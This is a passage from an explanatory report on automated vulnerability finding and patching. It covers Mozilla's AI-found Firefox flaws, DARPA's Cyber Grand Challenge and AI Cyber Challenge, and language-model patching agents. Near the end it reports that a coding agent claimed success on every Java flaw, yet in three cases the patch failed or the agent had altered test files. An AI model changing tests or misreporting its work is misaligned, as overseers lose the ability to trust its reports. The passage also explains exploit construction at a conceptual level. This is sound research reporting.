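| Moderate | 80 | As serious as a high-rated flaw, except that the victim must take unusual and complex steps |
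| Low | 11 | The flaw is annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash |

An attacker usually can't take over a computer with a single flaw rated high, because Firefox runs the code of web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges. The attacker usually needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox and may also have to get past the operating system's protections. Mozilla rates a flaw high based on symptoms such as a sanitizer's report of a memory error. It generally doesn't build exploits to see what an attacker could do, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more flaws. The 180 flaws are therefore ones that might contribute to an attack, and probably far fewer would be enough on their own.

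Mozilla published a small sample of the reports behind its recent fixes. The flaws include a 15-year-old one in the handling of one page element and a 20-year-old one in code that transforms documents. Another, which fuzzers had missed for years, appeared when a table had more than 65,535 rows, too many for the space that held the count. Several flaws offered ways to escape the sandbox. To look for these, the agent could alter Firefox's code to imitate an attacker who already controlled a web page's process, as long as the altered code ran only inside the sandbox.

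The agents' logs also recorded many failed attempts at a type of escape that outside researchers had used in earlier years. Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block the whole type.

Some readers of Schneier's blog doubted the figure of 271, one of them because the release notes credited only three flaws to Claude. Mozilla explains that it groups flaws found internally under shared CVE numbers. Three of these numbers covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271, while the three flaws credited individually were ones Anthropic had reported earlier. Another reader objected that most of the 271 were not zero-days. They were zero-days by the usual definition, though not necessarily by Google's stricter one.

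It is harder to tell whether an ordinary audit would have found as many bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outside researchers reported 41 of them, and Mozilla's other internal methods, such as fuzzing, found only about 37. This is good evidence that agents found flaws that years of testing had missed. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because Mozilla had also assigned far more people to the work and improved its system, which had already found serious bugs with publicly available models.

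### Why a working proof matters

A language model can write a detailed and convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Producing the report takes almost no effort, but a maintainer may need hours to show that it is wrong. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that the share of reports that proved correct ranged from about 5 percent in 2025 at curl, a tool for transferring data, to 97 percent at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Part of this difference must come from who sends the reports and how carefully they check them, as well as from the models.

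A proof of vulnerability lets the maintainer run an input and see what happens instead of judging an argument. Software can do much of this checking before a person sees the report. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that generated 510 executable proofs for 50 open-source projects. Its developers had time to review and report only 100 of the findings, and at the time of writing those reports had led to 12 CVE numbers for serious flaws. Human review remains useful even for the best systems. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.6 percent, leaving about 165 unconfirmed.

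A crash alone also does not establish that an attacker can exploit a bug. Big Sleep's query stopped SQLite by triggering a debugging check that the released version does not contain. Project Zero had to examine a release build to establish that the faulty write would corrupt memory there and that an attacker could probably exploit it.

Requiring proof can also make a system discard real flaws. One flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge crashed the program only on the second run, and Zhang and colleagues found that systems that ran each input once had discarded valid proofs. Other flaws never cause a crash. Google's agents found one in Chrome, more than 13 years old, that allowed a compromised web page process to make the browser read files on the user's computer. A sanitizer that checks for memory errors may not detect such a flaw, so a test has to show that the browser read a file it should not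 have.

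## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge was the first large test of fuzzing and symbolic execution without human direction. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military, announced the contest in October 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. The entrants were cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. According to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the machines had to find and patch flaws within seconds instead of the usual months.

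Of the 104 teams that registered, 28 took part in the qualifier in June 2015, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*. Seven reached the final, where the top three prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

### DECREE and the air gap

DARPA built a simplified operating system called DECREE for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services, such as opening a file or sending a message. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE has seven: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, get memory, give memory back and get random numbers. DECREE programs can't open files. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that having so few calls helped because anyone who builds a tool for symbolic execution has to write a model of what every system call does. Seven models were manageable, whereas writing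 300 would have taken up much of the teams' time.

The organizers wrote new programs for the event, planted flaws in them and gave the machines the compiled versions without source code. Each finalist ran on 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores in total. To keep people from helping the machines, DARPA required officials to remove wireless devices and disconnect every cable that crossed the boundary around them. Data could leave, for example carried by a robot, but no digital media could enter.

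### One program, round by round

The final had 96 rounds, though some accounts give 95, probably because the numbering starts at zero. Each round lasted at least four minutes, and 15 programs were usually in play. Suppose that in round 10 every machine receives a program that asks for a name and copies it into a 20-byte buffer without checking the name's length.

A machine's fuzzer soon tries a long name, and the program crashes. In the qualifier, a crash was enough to prove a flaw, but the final required the machine to do one of two harder things. It could make the program crash with two of the processor's registers holding values agreed in advance, including the register that holds the address of the next instruction. This represented taking control of a computer. Or it could make the program reveal four consecutive bytes from a block of secret data, which represented theft.

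Mechanical Phish, a finalist from the University of California, Santa Barbara, could build the first kind of exploit from the crash. It could trace the long name through the program symbolically and determine that bytes 21 to 24 overwrite the address the program jumps to when the function ends. It then added two conditions: the first 20 bytes must contain the attacker's instructions, and the next four must hold the address of those instructions. A constraint solver found a name that met both.

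If the machine submits this exploit in round 10, the organizers' computers start running it against rivals in round 11. Patches take one round longer. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), if a machine submits a repaired program in round 11, its copy goes offline in round 12 and the new version starts running in round 13. Rivals can download the repaired program during round 12 and look for remaining flaws, much as attackers study published patches.

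Teams could add code that crashed or slowed analysis tools, and one such trap froze the organizers' own display system. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), which describes how the group built Mechanical Phish, reports that the team did not dare run its heavier analysis on rivals' patches.

### Why a patch could cost more than a flaw

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring system they designed. In each round, a machine received a score for every program in play:

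**score = availability × security × evaluation**

Availability ran from 0 to 1. The organizers tested whether the machine's copy still worked and how much extra memory, time and file space it used, and took the worse of the two results. The first 5 percent of extra time or memory carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the machine's copy that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine successfully attacked, so attacking three of them gave 1.5. The published totals are these scores multiplied by 100.

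Suppose a program has 12 rounds left and the machine has no exploit of its own. The machine can leave the program alone, install a perfect patch, or install a patch that blocks every attack but slows the program enough to halve its availability. Installing either patch takes the program offline for one round, in which it scores zero.

| Choice | A rival's attack succeeds every round unless blocked | No rival ever has a working attack |
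|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw | 12 × 1 = 12 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Install a perfect patch | 0 + 11 × 2 = 22 | 0 + 11 × 2 = 22 |
| Install a slow patch | 0 + 11 × 0.5 × 2 = 11 | 0 + 11 × 0.5 × 2 = 11 |

The slow patch scores less than letting a rival break in every round. Even the perfect patch loses two points if nobody was going to attack. The organizers designed the penalty to reflect the behavior of real operators, who avoid downtime and often reject protections that slow their systems. But they did not tell the finalists how steeply the score would fall beyond the penalty-free allowance, so the teams had to guess how much slowdown to accept.

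### Mayhem

ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, won with its system Mayhem. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018), the company's chief executive, reports that fuzzing found 67 percent of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution the other 33 percent. Brumley cautions that these figures count each bug only under the method that made the final discovery. Often the symbolic executor reached a promising part of the program and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw.

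The program in the earlier example accepts only messages starting with OPEN. The solver can supply those four letters, and the fuzzer can then use that message as a new seed and quickly try longer versions until the program crashes. Mechanical Phish combined the two methods in much the same way.

Mayhem prepared several patches for each program. Some added general protections, such as a known value beside each buffer. Others added a check where Mayhem had found a particular flaw. Mayhem generated tests from the original program and ran them on each patched version to see whether it still worked and how much it had slowed down. If a patch slowed the program by 5 percent or more, Mayhem might keep running the flawed original unless there were signs that someone was attacking it. According to Team Shellphish, Mayhem patched only 10 programs in the final.

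Machine learning played very little part in the challenge. The rules in DARPA (2014) list fuzzing, symbolic execution, constraint solving and several other kinds of program analysis, but not machine learning. Neither Brumley's description of Mayhem nor Shoshitaishvili and colleagues' description of Mechanical Phish mentions a trained model. All seven finalists used American Fuzzy Lop, a coverage-guided fuzzer that works by trial and error but doesn't use results from one program when testing another. The systems also followed rules that people had written beforehand to choose when to patch.

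### The result

| Machine | Final score | Programs it exploited on rivals' machines | Programs rivals exploited on its machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and had the fewest of its own exploited, but it came third because it patched too much. Team Shellphish, which built it, expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the programs, roughly the share that entrants had crashed in the qualifier, so it set the system to patch almost everything once. Rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 programs. Mechanical Phish lost around 17,000 points while its programs were offline, and it had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches because they broke a program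 or slowed it too much. The team calculated afterward that Mechanical Phish would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched a program only after attacking it. Having an exploit of its own was a sign that rivals might soon have one too.

A machine that did nothing would probably have come third. The pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, estimates that it would have scored 258,500 points, and Team Shellphish estimates 255,678. The estimates differ because Team Shellphish assumed that once an attack on a program had worked, it would keep working every round, whereas fuzyll counted only the rounds in which an attack succeeded. Both estimates could be too high, since some exploits may have failed against every patched rival but would have worked on an idle machine. Team Shellphish thinks there were few such exploits because Mayhem left so many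 programs unpatched.

Mayhem's breakdown was an accidental test of this. It broke down around the middle of the final and did little for much of the rest, but kept its lead. In fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it was 11,360 points ahead of the idle machine after 27 rounds and finished 11,542 ahead, so it earned nearly all of that advantage in the first third of the contest.

The final was a weak test of the patches because 62 of the programs never faced a working attack. The qualifier tested defense better because the organizers ran their own attacks against every patch. After two and a half weeks of development, the system that became Mechanical Phish prevented crashes in 49 of the qualifier's 131 programs. The successful attacks in the final were fairly simple. According to Chris Eagle (2017), one of the organizers, most exploited overflows on the stack, the area of memory where the name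 buffer in the example would sit. But at least five of the 20 exploited programs had flaws that the organizers had not intended, so the machines were not only finding planted ones.

### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem then entered the annual capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the same city. In the tournament, teams of experts try to steal secret data from one another's computers. That year it used DECREE and the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that a machine could compete.

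Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, according to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). The team above it had 73,368 and the winning team, PPP, had 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at various times, but its score probably overstates how close it was to them, since the format gave plenty of points for keeping programs running.

Brumley, who mentored PPP, recalls that its members suspected a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track a very complicated sequence of branches. People were better at guessing which code deserved attention and at inventing new kinds of attack.

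The members of Shellphish had also qualified, and they ran Mechanical Phish alongside their own work and came tenth. Mechanical Phish used the messages they typed while exploring a program as seeds for its fuzzer, so the fuzzer got deeper into the program than it could have alone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that Mechanical Phish found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities this way.

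### Rewarding attack and defense together

The machines in this contest would not have met the "clearly defensive" standard that safety researchers proposed in 2021. In the qualifier, a machine that attacked but did not defend scored zero, while a successful attack doubled the score of a machine that also defended. The final rewarded attacking more. Price and colleagues give the example of a match between two machines, one of which does nothing. If the other only attacks, and succeeds, it wins each round by 4 points to 1. If it only defends, both score 2.

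The organizers rewarded attacks for a defensive reason, since a working attack is the most convincing proof that a flaw exists. But the format also rewarded behavior with no use in defense. One team's exploits went into an endless loop after stealing the secret, apparently to slow the victim's other programs. Several teams put back doors in their own patches so that they could break into any rival that copied the patches, though none did.

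Team Shellphish published all of Mechanical Phish after the contest, including the part that writes exploits. Brumley instead set aside Mayhem's offensive abilities to turn it into a product, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*.

### What carried over to real software

Of the systems' abilities, finding flaws transferred best to real software. In a separate study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. It found 13,875 new bugs and 250 exploits that would let an attacker run commands. Mechanical Phish could also handle Linux programs, but only if they used very few system calls. It wrote exploits using a fixed list of techniques and could not first steer a program into a vulnerable state, as human experts often do. In the final, it found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs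 but produced only 15 exploits, partly because of its own bugs.

Automatic patching was harder to transfer to software outside the contest. The contest programs were small, self-contained and mostly compiled without optimization, which made them easier to take apart and rebuild. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues did not expect their method to work well on programs as large as a browser or word processor, because it could treat an ordinary number as a memory address and break the program.

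The patches also often left the underlying flaw in place. DARPA wanted machines to correct the specific flaw in each program, and it penalized extra memory and time partly to discourage general protections that only make flaws harder to exploit. But it had also padded the tiny programs with a PDF file and a calculation that read through it, so that small changes would not look like huge slowdowns. Teams discovered that they could delete the padding and use the memory and time this saved for general protections. Mechanical Phish's patches used no knowledge of the particular flaw.

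For its next contest, which began in 2023, DARPA moved to real open-source software and to systems that include large language models (DARPA, 2025).

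## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in August 2023 and ran it for two years with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. The cyber reasoning systems again worked without human help, but this time they had their targets' source code and could use commercial language models. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven won $2 million each and advanced to the final.

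The machines no longer attacked one another, and they could prove a flaw with just an input that crashed the program. This brought the design closer to the 2021 agenda's "clearly defensive" rule.

### The tasks

For the final, the organizers took 24 projects from OSS-Fuzz, 14 in C and 10 in Java, according to Zhang and colleagues. They ranged from a 16,000-line library for reading photo metadata to Wireshark, a 4.9-million-line program that records and analyzes network traffic. The organizers modeled most of the flaws on old, published ones but wrote them themselves, so a language model could not simply recall the answers from its training data. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also forbade teams to compare a task's code with the project's public version, a comparison that would have exposed the planted flaws immediately.

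Sixteen of the 48 scored tasks covered a whole codebase, much like a check before a release. In the other 32, the system received a codebase and a proposed change, and had to find flaws the change introduced or exposed. In the example program that accepts messages starting with OPEN, such a change might delete the length check before the copy. Systems had 12 hours for a whole codebase and 6 for a change, and they worked on up to eight tasks at once.

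The organizers also sent out 13 reports in the format that static analyzers use. Static analyzers look for flaws without running the program, and they often raise false alarms. Eight of the reports were true and five were false, and the systems had to tell them apart.

The final began on June 26, 2025, and lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems could reach the approved models and the files they needed to build the software, but not the rest of the internet. The teams lost access to their own machines when the round opened, so nobody could restart a system that crashed.

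### How the scoring worked

| Submission | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that reliably makes the program fail |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A change that removes at least one flaw and passes the project's tests |
| Verdict on a report | 0.5 to 1 | A correct judgment that the report is true or false |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A correct statement of which proof, patch and report concern the same flaw |

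Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights reflect how much of a developer's time each submission saves, or wastes if it is wrong. Proofs, patches and verdicts lose value steadily until they are worth half at the deadline:

**time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)**

A correct bundle earns half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to one of the organizers' reports. A bundle with a wrong link loses points instead. The total for each task is then multiplied by an accuracy factor, where *r* is the share of counted submissions that were right:

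**accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴**

Suppose a system has 12 hours to examine the OPEN program. After 3 hours it submits a message that overflows the buffer. Three quarters of the time remains, so the time multiplier is 0.875 and the proof earns 0.875 × 2 = 1.75 points. After 6 hours it submits a patch that adds the missing length check. The time multiplier is now 0.75, so the patch earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points.

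The organizers send a report about this overflow at hour 4, and the system correctly judges the report true at hour 8. The time limit for a verdict starts when the report arrives, so half of the time remains and the verdict earns 0.75 points. A bundle linking all three items earns half of 6.25, plus 3, or 6.125 points. The total is 13.125 points.

A few useless patches lower the system's score only slightly. If it also submitted one patch that fixed nothing, four of its five submissions would be right and it would keep 99.8 percent of its points. With 12 useless patches, it would keep only 68 percent, or about 9 points. A wrong bundle lowers the score more. If the patch in the bundle fixed some other flaw, the bundle would subtract 3.125 points instead of adding 6.125, and the task would be worth about 3.9 points.

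After the deadline, the organizers tested each patch against every known input that triggered the flaw, including inputs from rival teams. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found could therefore fail. A system could also earn points for patching a flaw it had never triggered, which the semifinal had not allowed.

### What the systems found

The semifinal took place in August 2024. Nearly 40 systems examined versions of five projects: the Linux kernel, SQLite, the web server Nginx, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika. The organizers had planted 59 flaws in them. DARPA (2024) reports that the systems together found 22 of these flaws (37 percent) and patched 15 (25 percent). Of the patched flaws, 11 were in C and four in Java. The systems also found one real bug in SQLite.

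DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the 2025 final because it first miscounted the planted flaws. The later study uses the corrected total but has a higher count of real flaws.

| Count | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 planted flaws | Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* | The organizers' original total, which DARPA later withdrew |
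| 63 planted flaws | DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues | The known flaws in the scored tasks, including a few real ones that the organizers came across while preparing them |
| 54 found | Carney and DARPA | Known flaws that at least one of the seven systems found |
| 43 patched | Carney and DARPA | Known flaws that at least one system patched |
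| 18 real flaws | Carney and DARPA | Unplanned flaws known by the award ceremony: 6 in C, one of which the maintainers also found and fixed, and 12 in Java |
| 25 real flaws | Zhang and colleagues | Distinct unplanned flaws in 10 projects, counted after the contest |

The corrected total is 63 planted flaws, of which the systems found 54 (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). News reports from the day of the ceremony, such as CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, give the older figures of 77 and 61 percent. DARPA's corrected announcement says in one place that the systems patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified, but that is the share of all planted flaws. The systems patched 80 percent of the flaws they found.

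The increase since the semifinal cannot all be credited to better systems, because the projects, flaws and patching rules had changed and only the best seven teams remained.

The number of real flaws rose from 18 to 25, and neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues explain why. Carney, who managed the program for DARPA, said at the ceremony that disclosure to the maintainers was still under way, so later checking probably confirmed more of the findings. The systems patched 12 of the 25, a lower share than for the planted flaws. In the August count, they had patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C.

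### What a success cost

DARPA said the average cost was about $152 per task and compared this with bounties for human bug hunters, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Carney's slides define the figure as the cost of one successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so it is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at DARPA's average of $152 each. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. One system sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. DARPA's average therefore probably includes many repeated proofs of the same flaw.

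Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each. This overestimates the cost per flaw for a single system, because seven teams were working on the same flaws. Trail of Bits, which came second, spent $39,600 and patched 19 planted flaws, or about $2,100 per patched flaw. These figures exclude the two years of work that went into building the systems.

### Three designs

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined as many methods as it could. Its system, Atlantis, had one subsystem for C, one for Java and one for both. The C subsystem ran several fuzzers in parallel and shared useful inputs among them. The Java subsystem looked for calls to sensitive functions, such as those that open files, and tried to reach them with data an attacker could control. The third subsystem used language models to write inputs and programs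 that generate inputs. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that this third subsystem produced 71 percent of the system's proofs that passed the organizers' automatic checks.

Atlantis also had eight different patching agents. The team trained a small open model, Llama, to choose which parts of the code an agent should see before writing a patch. Trail of Bits, which compared the seven designs in *AIxCC finals* (2025), knew of no other finalist that used a custom model. Atlantis gave each task its own group of computers so that a failure on one task would not stop the others.

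Trail of Bits, a New York security company, used language models more selectively. Its engineers divided the work in its system, Buttercup, into fixed steps and used a model only where ordinary tools weren't good enough. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they expected mid-priced ones to manage small, well-defined jobs. One such job was writing inputs to help the fuzzers get started. Four agents then shared the patching: one looked for the cause of a crash, one planned a repair, one wrote it, and one studied failed attempts.

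Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave the models the most independence. Its system, RoboDuck, started with a list of suspected flaws from language models and a static analyzer. A model then assessed each suspected flaw, and the system used the probabilities the model assigned to its answers as a measure of confidence that took little compute. Agents tried to prove and patch the most promising ones. RoboDuck could also submit a patch without a proof, but only after 45 minutes and if its other patches were doing well.

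| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Points for proofs | 79.7 | 52.5 | 58.1 |
| Points for patches | 171.1 | 101.2 | 110.3 |
| Points for verdicts | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Points for bundles | 136.4 | 65.3 | 53.6 |
| Accuracy penalty | −0.4 | −0.6 | −16.3 |
| **Final score** | **392.8** | **219.4** | **210.7** |
| Spending on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
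| Spending on language models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |

Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

### Why the scores differed so much

Theori found more flaws than Trail of Bits and led it by 227 points to 220 before the accuracy penalty. Theori lost second place because it submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks, and fewer than a third of its counted patches were correct.

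Team Atlanta led mostly because its system kept running. Its rivals were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits made little progress after the third of the contest's seven phases, and Theori made little after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause was a Wireshark task in the third phase. Wireshark had 47 fuzz targets, and the compiled files for each took up about 21 gigabytes, or roughly a terabyte in all, so a system that did not manage disk space carefully could crash. Theori's RoboDuck may also have failed to clean up after earlier tasks, since it was still querying models about a first-phase task during the third phase. The surviving records are too incomplete to confirm either explanation.

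Other teams lost even more to ordinary software bugs. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug, an academic team, found 41 planted flaws, nearly as many as Atlantis, but it scored only 14 points for patches because of a bug in how it submitted them. It came sixth with 105.0 points. The main scheduling computer of the last-placed team, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and never recovered. Atlantis also failed silently on one Java project, doing no useful work on its tasks. In *AIxCC Final and Team Atlanta*, Team Atlanta recalls that balancing new methods with stability was its greatest challenge.

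The scoring widened Team Atlanta's lead over Trail of Bits. Of the 173-point margin, only 27 points came from proofs, while 70 came from patches and 71 from bundles. Nearly all the teams' bundles linked a proof to a patch that the system had written in response to that proof, so the link required little extra reasoning. A team that patched more flaws earned points for that work and then half as much again for bundling it.

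The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which design was best at finding or fixing flaws. A high score shows that a design worked, but a low score may only mean that the system crashed. Team Atlanta spent the most and won, but spending is also hard to interpret because a team stops spending money on a system once it crashes. Theori earned the most points per dollar of the three.

The study's lead author and many of its co-authors had helped build Atlantis, which is a reason for some caution. But they worked from the organizers' database, checked their descriptions with rival teams, and gave Team Atlanta less credit for superior methods than its score might suggest.

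### Fuzzing alone, and what language models added

When Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing alone in the laboratory, it triggered 34 of the 63 flaws. They gave each relevant fuzz target 16 processor cores for up to six hours, ran the test three times, and counted a flaw if any run triggered it. The table compares the results with what the seven finalists found in the contest.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the finalists | Found by neither |
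|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The figure for C is high partly because the organizers made many flaws in three of the C projects easy to find, so that they could test patching and the handling of duplicates. Java was harder because its inputs often had to follow complicated formats and the starting inputs were poorer. Many Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which slows a fuzzer down.

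Fuzzing also had some advantages in the rerun. The researchers tested only fuzz targets that they knew could reach a flaw, and the fuzzers didn't share their computers with dozens of other jobs. But longer runs or better starting inputs might have found more flaws.

Language models probably account for most of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found. Trail of Bits, Theori and another finalist, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, relied on basic fuzzing plus language models, and all three found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Nobody reran the systems with their language models switched off, so there is no controlled comparison.

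Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that supplied a code change. A model could read the change, work out what had become unsafe and write an input to trigger it. Two teams also had directed fuzzers, which concentrate on chosen parts of a program, but in these tasks they found no flaws that the other teams missed. This suggests that reading the change mattered more than steering a fuzzer toward it.

Models also helped create files in complicated formats, such as a PDF with an embedded form. Most teams had the model write a short Python program to build such a file instead of writing the bytes directly.

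The two C flaws nobody found were in curl and required scrambled or encrypted input. The other five were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where a single fuzz target led to six flaws that caused hangs or exhausted memory. One hang occurred so often that the fuzzers rarely got past it. The systems also tended to treat different hangs as duplicates because they looked alike. No team tried the obvious workaround of temporarily patching the first hang to look for other flaws.

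Individual systems also missed many flaws that plain fuzzing could find. One was an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space that holds it. Only Trail of Bits handled it correctly, because detecting it required a less common sanitizer. In another case, one long function contained five separate overflows, and some systems discarded all but one as duplicates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably ran ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent throughout the contest could have finished in the top three.

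### Using the systems after the contest

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems. Four did so on the day of the results, and the other three were to follow within weeks. DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for teams that applied the technology to important software. By February 2026, finalists' systems had found real bugs in the Linux kernel and the printing software CUPS, according to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation.

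For most outsiders, though, the published code was hard to use. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems and found that they depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Every team had also built its own tools for tasks such as controlling model spending and testing patches, so each set needed separate upkeep. None of the systems could easily be split into components, so nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent without rebuilding one of them.

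Some teams released simpler versions of their systems, including an edition of Buttercup that could run on a laptop (Trail of Bits, 2025). But OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS* (2026), a set of conference slides, describes the published systems as largely unmaintained.

Chin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Atlantis, built OSS-CRS to solve these problems. This common framework runs the systems on an ordinary computer, caps what each may spend on language models, and lets them exchange inputs, proofs and patches. It works with the more than 1,000 projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz. Adapting each of the three bug-finding parts of Atlantis took between one and about four person-days. The researchers left out some components, including concolic execution, which had contributed 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results in the contest.

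They then ran the adapted Atlantis on eight open-source projects. Each run lasted up to 24 hours, used 16 processor cores and could spend at most $50 on language models. In March 2026 they reported 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. Maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six. In the abstract of the version they presented in August, they reported only seven bugs in six projects, one of them of high severity (USENIX, 2026). The abstract doesn't explain the change, but the maintainers may have rejected or downgraded some of the reports. Even seven bugs is a good return on at most $400 of model use, although the $400 excludes the cost of the computer and of the people who reviewed the results.

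By August, OSS-CRS included components from all seven finalists and had become an Open Source Security Foundation project. Language models had improved a great deal since the contest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and generated patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain greater privileges. The model access for this work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

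## How automatic patches are written and checked

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge wrote patches in a loop. A language model looked for the cause of a flaw and proposed a change, and ordinary software then tested the change. If a test failed, the model received the error message and tried again.

### The patching loop

The program in the earlier example checks for the letters OPEN and copies the rest of the message into a 128-byte buffer. A fuzzer exposed the flaw by crashing the program with the message OPEN followed by 200 letters. The patching system starts with this message, the source code and the sanitizer's report, which lists the functions that were active when the program crashed.

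The mistake in this small program is in one of the listed functions, but larger software may crash long after the mistake and in a different part of the code. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only about 60 percent of fixes changed a function on the list. The paper's system, Kumushi, mutates the crashing input for 12 hours to find more inputs that crash the program. It records which functions run each time and gives the model the 20 that seem most closely connected to the flaw.

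A program that hangs leaves even less evidence. PatchIsland, the patch-writing part of Team Atlanta's contest system, reran Java programs that hung and took 30 snapshots of the active functions to find the infinite loop (Kim, Min and colleagues, *PATCHISLAND*, 2026). Even so, seven of the contest's 63 planted flaws were not fixed by any finalist or by either of two other agents that Zhang and colleagues tested afterward. Four of the seven were infinite loops.

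Suppose the model's first patch for the OPEN program enlarges the buffer to 256 bytes. This does not fix the flaw, but it passes all three usual checks.

| Check | What passing it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build the program | The changed code compiles | Almost everything, since the flawed original compiled too |
| Rerun the proof of vulnerability | The known message no longer causes a detectable error | A message with 300 letters, which overflows the larger buffer |
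| Run the project's tests | The features that developers thought to test still work | Damage to anything else, such as a patch that rejects valid messages longer than any in the tests |

Kim and colleagues call a patch that passes all three checks plausible, and reserve the word correct for one that repairs the underlying flaw.

The agent that writes a patch should not also judge whether it passes. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code reported success on all 19 Java flaws it received. When the researchers ran the tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had changed the test files.

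### Plausible patches that experts rejected

To measure how often plausible patches are wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 contest flaws to two agents in a laboratory. One was Claude Code, and the other was a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that only searched the code and wrote patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received a working proof and a crash report for every flaw. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks.

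Claude Code produced plausible patches for 53 flaws, but the experts judged 20 of them (38 percent) wrong, leaving 33 flaws fixed. The minimal agent produced plausible patches for 57 flaws, but 26 (46 percent) were wrong, leaving 31 fixed. The model use cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for the minimal agent. Checking each agent's patches took a week of expert work.

The wrong patches failed in several ways:

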